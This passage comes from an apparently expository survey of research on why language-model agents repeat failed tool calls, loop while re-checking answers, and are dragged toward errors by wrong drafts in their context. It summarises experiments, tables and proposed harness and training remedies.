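| Bare note that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when the longer version named the argument the model should have used. Placing the failure earlier in the history reduced repeats only slightly, so recency explains little of the effect. Although each failure gave the agent more evidence against the call, a second failure made another repeat more likely, and a third increased the likelihood again by a smaller amount.

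When the history contained a different wrong call and its error, most of the effect disappeared. This rules out the idea that any failure makes any plausible call more likely. Some of the remaining effect is probably copying too, because the two wrong calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their words.

The bare note worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed call, not from explaining the error well. A description may still help the agent find the right call, but this measurement does not capture that.

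The error message's length could also explain the repetition, since it is longer than a neutral acknowledgment. Gumaan padded the neutral message to the same number of tokens as the error. The copying term was then 16.64 nats and the meaning term 2.43, compared with 14.50 and 2.84 with the short message. The two pairs have different totals, so they may come from different samples of calls, but the copying term is much larger in both. At least in very small models, this failure depends far more on particular content in the history than on the number of tokens.

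The experiment does not show what happens inside the models. Gumaan points to induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow. They would fit the result well, because once the model has written the tool's name, the earlier call supplies a continuation to copy, and each copied token makes the match longer.

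### Six ways of handling a failure

Gumaan next let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 ToolShed tasks, with up to six steps per task. The six harnesses differed in how they recorded failures or restricted the model's output. An exact repeat is a failed call that is identical to one that had already failed in the same run. A run ends in a loop if it reaches the step limit after repeating an action.

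| Harness | Tasks solved | Exact repeats among failed calls | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard history | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Standard history and "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard history and ban at decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban at decoding | 33% | 7% | 4% |

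Deleting the failure from the context led to the most repetition. It removes the text that the model might copy, but it also restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake. Under greedy decoding, the model always produces the same call from the same context. The 80% figure is close to the maximum possible in six steps. An agent that makes one good call and then the same bad call five times exactly repeats an earlier failure in four of its five failed calls. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it, and that the difference must not be the failed call itself.

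The description meets both conditions. The harness generates it from the error type, without calling the model again. It includes the tool's name and the problem, such as an unrecognized argument, but omits the failed tool call. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 16%, although with 24 tasks the confidence interval for the change just includes zero.

The harness enforces the ban while the model is generating text. It stores each failed call as a sequence of tokens, and when the output so far matches all but the last token of a stored sequence, it sets that last token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way. The ban cut exact repeats to 8% and used no extra context. In the few runs where a repeat survived, the repeated text was not a well-formed call.

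Neither method raised task success. The ban left it at 10 of 24 tasks, and the description lowered it to 8, a difference that could be chance. One reason success did not improve is that the model had other weaknesses that no change to the history would fix. In 18% of its actions across the runs, it wrote prose where the harness needed a tool call, for example announcing that it had canceled a meeting without calling the cancellation tool.

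In one of the 24 tasks, the ban achieved little. The agent had to convert 88 kilometers to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance correctly, but its file-saving call contained a nested function that the harness could not parse. With the standard history, it wrote that call five times in a row. With the ban, it kept the faulty call but added fragments of the error message as an extra argument.

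Gumaan also counted repeats after putting each call's arguments in a standard order. The rates did not change, so the model was not getting around the ban by reordering arguments. But this count treats a call with an added argument as new, so it does not catch the workaround in the file-saving run. The description did not help on this task either, and the agent again wrote the same call five times.

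By contrast, the "do not repeat" instruction raised success from 10 tasks to 14, but the fall in exact repeats was too uncertain to count as an effect. The agent also used fewer tokens per run, 47 compared with 67. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and the instruction may have made the model more careful generally. Later in the paper, Gumaan attributes higher success to the description and more repetition to the instruction, but the table's results contradict both claims.

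These results come from one very small model, run once per task with each harness. Greedy decoding also exaggerates the harm of deletion, because an agent that samples its output can make a different choice given the same context.

### Blocking repeated calls in other agents

Other harnesses block a repeated call after the model writes it but before it runs. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, no run of the 0.75-billion-parameter model had more than 29 identical calls with Mingbird, a harness that intercepts repeated calls. With the harness pi, 12 of the 18 runs had more than 100. The harnesses differ in other ways, so the blocking may not explain the whole gap.

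In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a blocker on Qwen3-8B that refused duplicate tool calls and returned the earlier result. They define a loop as a call that has the same arguments as an earlier one and returns the same observation, whether or not the original call failed. Their tasks come from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into sequences of tool calls, and the harness summarized long histories. The success rate was about the same with the blocker (25.3%) as without it (25.1%). The blocker stopped duplicate calls from running, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

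Chen and colleagues then trained the model to stop repeating itself. Whenever an agent repeated itself and later did something else, they trained the model to prefer the later action at the point of repetition. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose by less than a percentage point. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one often gave up and submitted an answer, which saves steps but does not solve the task. Such submissions rose from 3.6% to 24.0% of the choices made at those points.

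The same training raised success by about seven points in the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. Larger models may make better use of the steps they save, but the training could also have improved their choices in other ways.

### Do larger models copy failed calls too?

In Gumaan's tests, the gain was less negative for larger models in the same family. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan argued against relying on this estimate and asked researchers with better hardware to test larger models.

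Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) made this measurement in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, using 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain was +0.45 nats per token in the smaller group and +0.52 in the larger, so the record of a failure usually made a repeat less likely. In about 12% of cases, it made a repeat more likely. The measurement was exploratory and left out the two Gemma 4 models because their format did not suit it. The failed calls also differed from Gumaan's, so we cannot use the two studies to determine the model size at which the gain changes sign. They do show that the negative gain is not a general property of tool-using agents.

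For larger models, then, a record of what has already happened can help an agent avoid repeating a call. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at 150 points where the agent had repeated a call, sampling its next action at a temperature of 0.7. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record in place and in 43.3% with the record deleted. With a one-line statement of the call and its result instead, it repeated the call in 17.6%.

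In a separate sample not selected for loops, deletion raised the rate from 3.3% to 48.8%. Deletion is therefore still a danger under sampling, which Gumaan's test was too limited to establish. However, these were completed calls, not specifically failed ones, and an agent with no record of a successful search has good reason to run it.

A repeat can also be the right response to a failure. Woo and colleagues divided errors into four kinds. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response, but each of the other three kinds has one:

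- After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, the agent should repeat the call.
- If the error names a bad value, the agent should correct the value and call again.
- If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

In the first experiment, with the usual record of the failure, five of six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary faults, and Qwen3-8B never did. These models gave up on calls that would have worked. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the call after 98% of temporary faults but stopped after only 2% of permission errors. Banning it from repeating any failed call would prevent the useless retries after permission errors, but also the correct retries after temporary faults.

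Woo and colleagues also replaced the failed exchange with a note in the user's turn. Their note repeats the tool's name, its arguments and the error, unlike Gumaan's description. Without advice on what to do next, the note made models much more likely to call the tool again, which helped after temporary faults but did harm after permission errors. After permission errors, Qwen2.5-7B correctly stopped in every case with the standard history, but in only 30% of cases with the note. Adding a sentence that advised the agent to stop brought this back to 100%.

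When Woo and colleagues removed the failed exchange, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 tests, even when the note of advice ended with an instruction not to call any tool again. When they kept the exchange and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 tests. It also stopped more often when the history contained more failures, in 41 of 60 tests after two and 58 of 60 after three. In contrast, extra failures made Gumaan's small models more likely to repeat the call.

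Model size does not explain all of this. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permission errors with the standard history, 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% when the exchange stayed and the note followed in a new user turn. Keeping the exchange made little difference for most of the other models. A developer who replaces failed calls with descriptions to prevent copying in a small model could therefore cause endless retries in a larger one. Woo and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their tests, so their results don't show how often this would happen with sampling.

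### Fewer loops with less accurate observations

A loop can also persist because the agent's surroundings do not change. If an agent tries to open a locked door, it sees the same locked door afterwards, which gives it no reason to act differently. An error in the observation might then break the loop by accident.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found signs of this with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. It has four moving parts, each with two positions, and some parts lock others in place. The agent has to discover which parts lock which by trial and error. To solve the puzzle, it must move one particular part within 20 steps.

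On a physical robot, OpenAI's o1 model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position. It reached that rate after 11 steps with ordinary color images and 15 with exact descriptions. The model misjudged the result of its action in about 22% of steps with color images and about 5% with exact descriptions. With only ten trials for each type of input, the difference in speed could be due to chance, so Zenkri and Brock tested the effect of errors directly in a simulation.

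The simulation gave GPT-4o a written description of the parts. After each action, the program reported the opposite of the real outcome with a set probability. With accurate reports, the model solved 23.3% of trials. The success rate peaked at 2.85 times that level when 40% of the reports were false, and fell when more were false.

Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop when a sequence of at least three actions appeared more than once in a trial. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained one. Loops were least common at the same 40% noise level, about 26% below that figure. Settings with more loops tended to have lower success (correlation −0.69).

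This is weaker evidence about loops than Gumaan's controlled changes to the history. The noise changed both the loops and the success rate, so it may have helped in some other way, such as by prompting more varied exploration in a puzzle with only four parts to try. Each noise level had 30 trials, and both models are now old. False reports would also be a poor remedy in most tool-using tasks, since an agent searching for a fact, for example, needs accurate results.

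## Why does a model keep re-checking an answer it already has?

A model can also get stuck before it has used any tool, when there is no failed call to copy. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, checking their work as they go, and sometimes they never stop checking. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning often finds the answer to a contest problem, then repeats indefinitely that it will now give the answer in plain text. An agent writes this kind of text between tool calls, so a loop can use up the output limit before the agent acts.

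### Which models loop?

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the Phi-4 behavior while testing nine open reasoning models on the AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. The paper counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding, but larger ones looped less. Among Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. Training a small model on a larger one's output can also produce loops that the larger model rarely has. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop about as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning.

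How often a model loops also depends on the problem's difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, probably because they got stuck after finding the answer, and they found it more often when the problem was easy.

One problem asks for the probability that G is in the last pair when twelve letters are divided into six alphabetized pairs. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the possible pairings correctly, then endlessly restated that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with only one of the student's. Both models had read the same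 text, so its length and content can't explain the loop alone, and some weakness in the student must contribute.

### An easy step back and a hard step forward

To see how such a weakness causes a loop, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task, walking through a network from a start point to a goal. The start leads to a hub with five paths out, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would always move forward under greedy decoding.

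The model easily learns to return to the start, but it struggles to learn which path to take from the hub. It therefore divides the 0.7 among the five paths, giving each 0.14, while the return keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the return, the model walks to the hub again, and the same choice sends it back. In general, if the easy step has probability *p* and the model cannot distinguish the right step from *n* − 1 others, the easy step wins whenever

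$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

An 85-million-parameter model reached the goal in 5.5% of greedy runs, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. The loops almost disappeared when shorter paths made the choice at the hub easier to learn.

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop but does not correct what it has learned. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal in 72% of runs and averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped on AIME problems at higher temperatures, but they still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

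In real reasoning, the easy step might be restating a fact or rechecking a sum, and the hard step might be finding the next idea. The letter problem fits this account, although nobody can list every step a real model could take and measure the probability of each.

### Making the same mistake again

Loops can also occur when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and starts over if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the path with the highest probability on one visit to the hub tended to have the highest on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable path, so it often repeated the same choice. On average, a run took its most frequently chosen path about 12 times, and only 44% of runs reached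 the goal. With sampling, about 99% did.

Copying its earlier choice cannot fully explain why the model kept taking the same path, because the second-ranked path, which greedy decoding did not take, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to slightly favor untried paths, the model stopped revisiting paths under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

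OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The mistake implied that the last digit must be zero, which was not allowed. The model detected this contradiction and started over. It then repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times, so checking exposed the error but did not help the model avoid it.

A loop that starts because of a learning error can continue because the repeated text strengthens it. In the version with the hard choice at the hub, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. As the resulting model looped, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. In a model trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

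### Meaning repeats before wording

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, examined this process in full-size models. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems in seven tasks. Three of the tasks involve long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places, and the other four are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. Numerical loops repeat digits, and statement loops repeat sentences.

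Statement loops were mostly a problem of reasoning models. They occurred in at most 3% of responses from the base and instruction-tuned open models, compared with 4% to 45% from the open reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. Their figures for two families suggest a reason:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
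|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops became less common as models got larger in both families, but numerical loops did not, so combining the two counts hides the trend. The findings on distillation don't conflict either. One distilled 8-billion-parameter model looped about half as often as Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B is a model of the same size, not its teacher.

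LoopBench is designed to provoke loops, and its instructions tell the model to show every step. The 7-billion-parameter model looped on 62% of LoopBench problems but about 7% of AIME problems. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, looped on 4.7% of LoopBench problems with extended thinking on.

To trace how a statement loop begins, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence and used those averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups. Before any text repeated word for word, the reasoning was already cycling through the same few groups. The sentences made the same points in different words, and many began with "But" or "Wait". A harness that checks only for identical text would miss this stage.

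The model's attention then helps keep the loop going. Most of it falls on the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones, in a V-shaped pattern. When the recent text is repetitive, it draws even more attention, and the model assigns a higher probability to the next repetition. If this is right, the content of the latest text matters more than the total amount of text. The evidence is observational, though, so the shift in attention could be partly a result of the loop.

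The early stage can serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$, which is higher when the model's internal activity resembles a loop. A running total adds up the excess over *r*, the average score in normal reasoning:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method keeps a running total of the scores. One high score has little lasting effect, because lower scores bring the total back towards zero. It flags a loop only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of loops before the wording repeated, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead.

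The alarm also went off in 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious drawback because loops are usually rare. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had statement loops in 4.5% of responses. If the alarm's 72% detection rate and 30% false-alarm rate held there, 1,000 responses would produce about 32 correct warnings and 287 false ones. A harness could safely respond to each alarm with a mild step, such as briefly raising the sampling temperature, but ending the response would cut off far more normal responses than looping ones.

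### How often does a re-check find an error?

Most redundant checks never become loops. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in the reasoning of four models on contest mathematics. Often about a third of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflections were re-checks of an earlier result, and the rest were mainly changes of strategy. About 85% to 95% of re-checks only confirmed the result. The models also reflected most on MATH500, which has easier problems than the AIME, so checking was not concentrated on the hardest problems.

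Long and colleagues interrupted re-checks to find out whether the occasional correction justifies them. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a re-check, the program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and to proceed. A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar re-checks in a collection of 10,000 and interrupted only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

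| Model | No interruption: accuracy (tokens) | All re-checks interrupted | Selected re-checks interrupted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% (11,361) | 79.56% (10,071) | 81.43% (10,386) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% (8,386) | 64.21% (7,467) | 65.78% (7,736) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% (10,293) | 81.21% (8,988) | 83.48% (9,379) |

Interrupting every re-check saved 11% to 13% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the few checks that found errors mattered. The selective version saved 8% to 9% and left accuracy about the same. The headline saving of 20.3% comes from interrupting every re-check by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points; the selective version saved 16.8% there.

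Interrupting the model with a weak phrase such as "No need to check" sometimes led it to announce another check, which triggered another interruption, and so on. It worked better to say that the matter was settled and direct the model to the next step.

Whether a model re-checks an answer often seems to depend partly on chance in sampling. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the first word of a reflection that only confirms earlier content, often "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. When they resampled from the same point, the model sometimes continued the solution instead. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with similar accuracy.

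This method needs no extra model, but it probably works better for preventing a loop than for ending one. Liu and colleagues noticed that repeating a confirmation sometimes made its first words more probable, until the text looped. By then, "wait" may be too probable for the block to apply.

### A checklist that leads to "verify again"

An agent's designer can also cause the problem by asking the agent for more checks. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) made a ReAct agent complete a five-point checklist after every three steps, reviewing its current state, consistency, assumptions, direction and next decision. Huang compared this with ordinary ReAct and with a single direct answer, running Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B on 60 problems with each method.

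The checklist caused repetition loops in 4 of Qwen's 60 runs and 14 of Llama's, while the other two methods had almost none. In a typical loop, the model reached an answer, wrote a question about whether it was correct or an instruction to verify it again, restated the answer, and repeated these steps until it hit the output limit. The longer outputs also contributed to truncation in a quarter of Llama's runs.

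The checks achieved very little. Huang audited 100 of them in Qwen's runs, and 90 were standard phrases reporting no problems. Across all 120 runs with the checklist, reflection changed one answer, which was wrong both before and after. These models are older than the strongest current ones, and the accuracy scores are imprecise because each subject had only ten problems, but the checklist did not beat both alternatives on any of those scores.

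Huang then moved the checking out of the model's prose and into the ReFlect harness, which uses ordinary program code to identify the type of problem and send it to a suitable tool. For one AIME problem about repeating decimals, an early version had the model write three short programs and ran all three. Two returned 392 and one returned 776, so the harness submitted 392, the correct answer, and stopped without leaving the model to decide whether to verify again.

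Across six models, the finished harness raised average success on five kinds of task from 26–35% to 41–56%. Much of the gain came from a program that tracks the state of the room in ALFRED, a set of household planning tasks. Without ALFRED, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average still rose from about 33% to 58%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from about 44% to 43%. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for using tools suited to particular tasks than for removing self-checks in general.

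### Training a model to stop

Standard reinforcement learning does little to teach a model when to stop, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. If a model finds the right answer, keeps checking and ends with a wrong one, a common method called GRPO penalizes every token equally, including those that led to the right answer.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, divide each response at the points where the model states an answer. Their method, DASH, rewards the segments that lead to a right answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one, with a penalty that grows the longer the wrong segment continues. It also reduces the reward for confirming a right answer again. After *k* right answers in a row, the next one earns the normal reward multiplied by

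$$d = \max(\gamma^k, \gamma_{\min})$$

where γ is less than 1. The first right answer gets full credit and each repetition gets less, down to a fixed minimum.

Lee and colleagues describe two AIME examples in which the original 4-billion-parameter model found the answer, abandoned it and ran out of tokens. After the training, the model checked the answer once and submitted it. Average gains across four mathematics tests were more modest. Adding DASH to GRPO raised accuracy from 56.95% to 57.48%, and adding it to a variant called DR-GRPO raised accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. However, adding DASH to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%.

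Responses were on average almost exactly as long as with DR-GRPO alone, but the model announced a change of approach 41% less often. This suggests that the training mainly changed how the model used its tokens.

### Does more thinking make answers worse?

Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as responses get longer, and took this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. Researchers often interpret this pattern the same way, but harder problems also lead to longer responses, and the difficulty could explain the drop in accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separated the two effects in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

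Suppose four chains of thought are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, one right and one wrong remain, so accuracy among the chains still running falls to 50%, although no answer has changed.

To measure this, Zhou and colleagues made a copy of each chain every 512 tokens and forced the copy to answer at once, while the original continued. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the forced answer at *T* tokens is right and 0 otherwise, let τ be the length at which the chain ends, and let $M(T)$ be the accuracy among chains still running at *T*. The change from *T* to a later point *T′* splits exactly into two parts:

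$$M(T') - M(T) = E[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] + \big(E[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - E[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]\big)$$

The first part is the change in answers among the chains that keep running. The second is the composition effect, which is the change in the average caused by other chains finishing.

On MATH-500, accuracy among the chains that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the composition effect, the change in the average as other chains finished and left the group, lowered accuracy by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by 4.4 points because the composition effect of −24.4 outweighed an improvement of 20.0. Continuing chains improved and the composition effect was negative in all 11 configurations, although in one, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the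 improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Average accuracy rose in one of the other configurations.

Many chains had probably not finished solving the problem when the program first forced an answer, so these improvements don't show that re-checking is useful. In a second, more direct experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the smaller model already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.6% of the continuations. At 348 of the points, it kept the right answer all four times, and most of the wrong answers came from a few problems.

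Continuing to think after reaching a right answer therefore does some harm, but far less than the falling curves suggest, at least in mathematics and in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Even a perfect stopping rule, which used the right answers to stop each chain at the best moment, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, while reducing token use by 39%. For the smaller model, every practical rule that reduced token use also lowered accuracy, by between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

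Continuing can also protect an answer. At 90 of the points where the smaller model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. The model gave the right answer in only 32% of cases when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but in 94% when allowed to continue, about the same as without the false correction.

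## How do earlier mistakes in the history affect the next attempt?

When Zhou and colleagues inserted one false sentence into a chain of thought, the model usually recovered if it could continue reasoning. An agent that retries a task has more to overcome, because its history can contain entire failed attempts. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a failed attempt affects the next one. The paper defines contextual drag as the tendency of a wrong attempt in the context to make similar errors more likely. This effect can persist even when the model has identified the attempt as wrong.

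### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in view

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems. Four sets came from mathematics contests, and the others were graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), general-knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux), questions about short programs (CRUXEval) and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. To limit costs, they ran GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the contest problems.

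Each model first solved the problems without seeing a draft solution. It then solved them again with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. Its instructions were to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

The drafts were real answers from the three open models that did best on each set. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems of medium difficulty, for which those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. A second attempt can help most on such problems, but the selection left only 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024. Each model attempted these 16 times per condition.

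| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

When given one wrong draft, GPT-5 went from 142 right answers out of 160 to 141, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, went from 83 to 28. GPT-5's score fell more on the AIME 2025 problems, from 87.5% to 81.7%.

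Most of the open models showed the headline loss of 10% to 20% on mathematics, but losses were often larger on other tasks. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 40.5% with one wrong draft and to 22.0% with two. A few weak models gained slightly on one contest, perhaps because the drafts came from stronger models and contained some useful steps.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's loss of accuracy depended on the instruction to check the draft. With the same kind of wrong draft but no such instruction, it solved 41.3% of the AIME 2024 problems instead of 17.5%, which is still about 11 points below its accuracy with no draft. The instruction had the opposite effect on some other models. On GPQA-Diamond, Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% with the instruction and 39.4% without it, compared with 66.8% when there was no draft. Changing the prompt therefore changed the size of the loss but did not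 eliminate it in these cases.

### New solutions with the old structure

Lower accuracy could mean that a model is following the draft or that it is simply distracted. The Game of 24 allows a more direct test, because its solutions are short enough to compare exactly. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers between 1 and 13, using each number once and using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

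Any such solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one node.

For example, suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the wrong draft is (1 + 2 × 3) × 4, which makes 28. Replacing the first multiplication sign with a plus sign gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4, which makes 24, so the distance is 1. The solution (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) also makes 24 but groups the numbers differently, so it is further from the draft.

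Cheng and colleagues measured how closely models' solutions resembled a wrong draft, with and without the models having read it. Across models, solutions resembled the draft more when the model had read it. The prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas, but this does not explain the difference, which remained when that permission was removed.

The example shows that a solution can be close to a wrong draft and still be right, so the distance between them measures the draft's influence but not whether that influence was harmful. The example also shows influence beyond the word-for-word copying that Gumaan measured in failed tool calls, since a model can write a different expression and still keep the draft's structure.

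### Knowing that the draft is wrong

Telling a model that an earlier draft is wrong does not reliably help, so failure to notice the error is probably only part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5%. Nemotron-32B improved from 67.5% to 76.9% with the warning, but scored 83.8% when given no draft. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0% with the warning.

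The warning worked best on MMLU-Redux, where five of the six models tested scored higher than they did with no draft. MMLU-Redux is multiple choice, so learning that one option is wrong makes a question easier. This can be only part of the explanation, because GPQA-Diamond is also multiple choice and all six models still scored lower there than they did with no draft.

A model that correctly judges a draft to be wrong may still do worse than it would with no draft. Cheng and colleagues looked only at responses in which the model had made this judgment correctly. On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% in these responses, compared with 51.9% with no draft, while Nemotron-32B scored 93.3%, above its no-draft score.

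Selecting only responses where the model's check succeeded probably favors easier problems and better reasoning, so some of Nemotron's gain may come from the selection. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even with this advantage, which makes its result more striking. Its accuracy did recover fully in the Game of 24 when its check succeeded, but across models, new solutions generally stayed closer to the draft than solutions written without one.

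### Refining the same answer repeatedly

In repeated refinement, each answer, right or wrong, becomes the draft for the next. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, fell gradually over the rounds. Majority voting over independent answers instead improved steadily as the number of answers grew. Independent attempts are not in each other's context, so a mistake in one cannot influence the others.

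The two rates from Liu and Meng's model help to explain the decline. Accuracy with a wrong draft is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, which is the ECR. For GPT-OSS-20B on the AIME 2024 problems, that is 17.5%. With a correct draft, it scored 73.1%, so it spoiled 26.9% of right answers, which is the EIR. If both rates stayed constant, repeated refinement would lead to a long-run accuracy of

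$$A^{*} = \frac{0.175}{0.175 + 0.269} \approx 0.39$$

This is well below the model's 51.9% with no draft. The estimate is rough because other models wrote the drafts, but it shows how drag can make refinement worse than a single attempt. A wrong draft makes the problem harder than it was at the start, which keeps ECR low.

### Filtering or rewriting the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to fix its mistakes and then solved the problem with the new version in its context. In the second, the model wrote a general strategy from the problem alone, kept only the correct steps of the draft that fitted the strategy, and solved the problem with those steps in its context.

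The table gives results on 132 GPQA-Diamond questions. In both methods, the final prompt did not include an instruction to check, so the fair comparison is with the results for a wrong draft without that instruction.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 38.2% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
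| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 18.8% | 25.2% | 45.3% |

Filtering recovered most or all of the loss, while rewriting recovered less than half. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft still influences the model as it rewrites. But the model produces the strategy in a call where it has not seen the draft.

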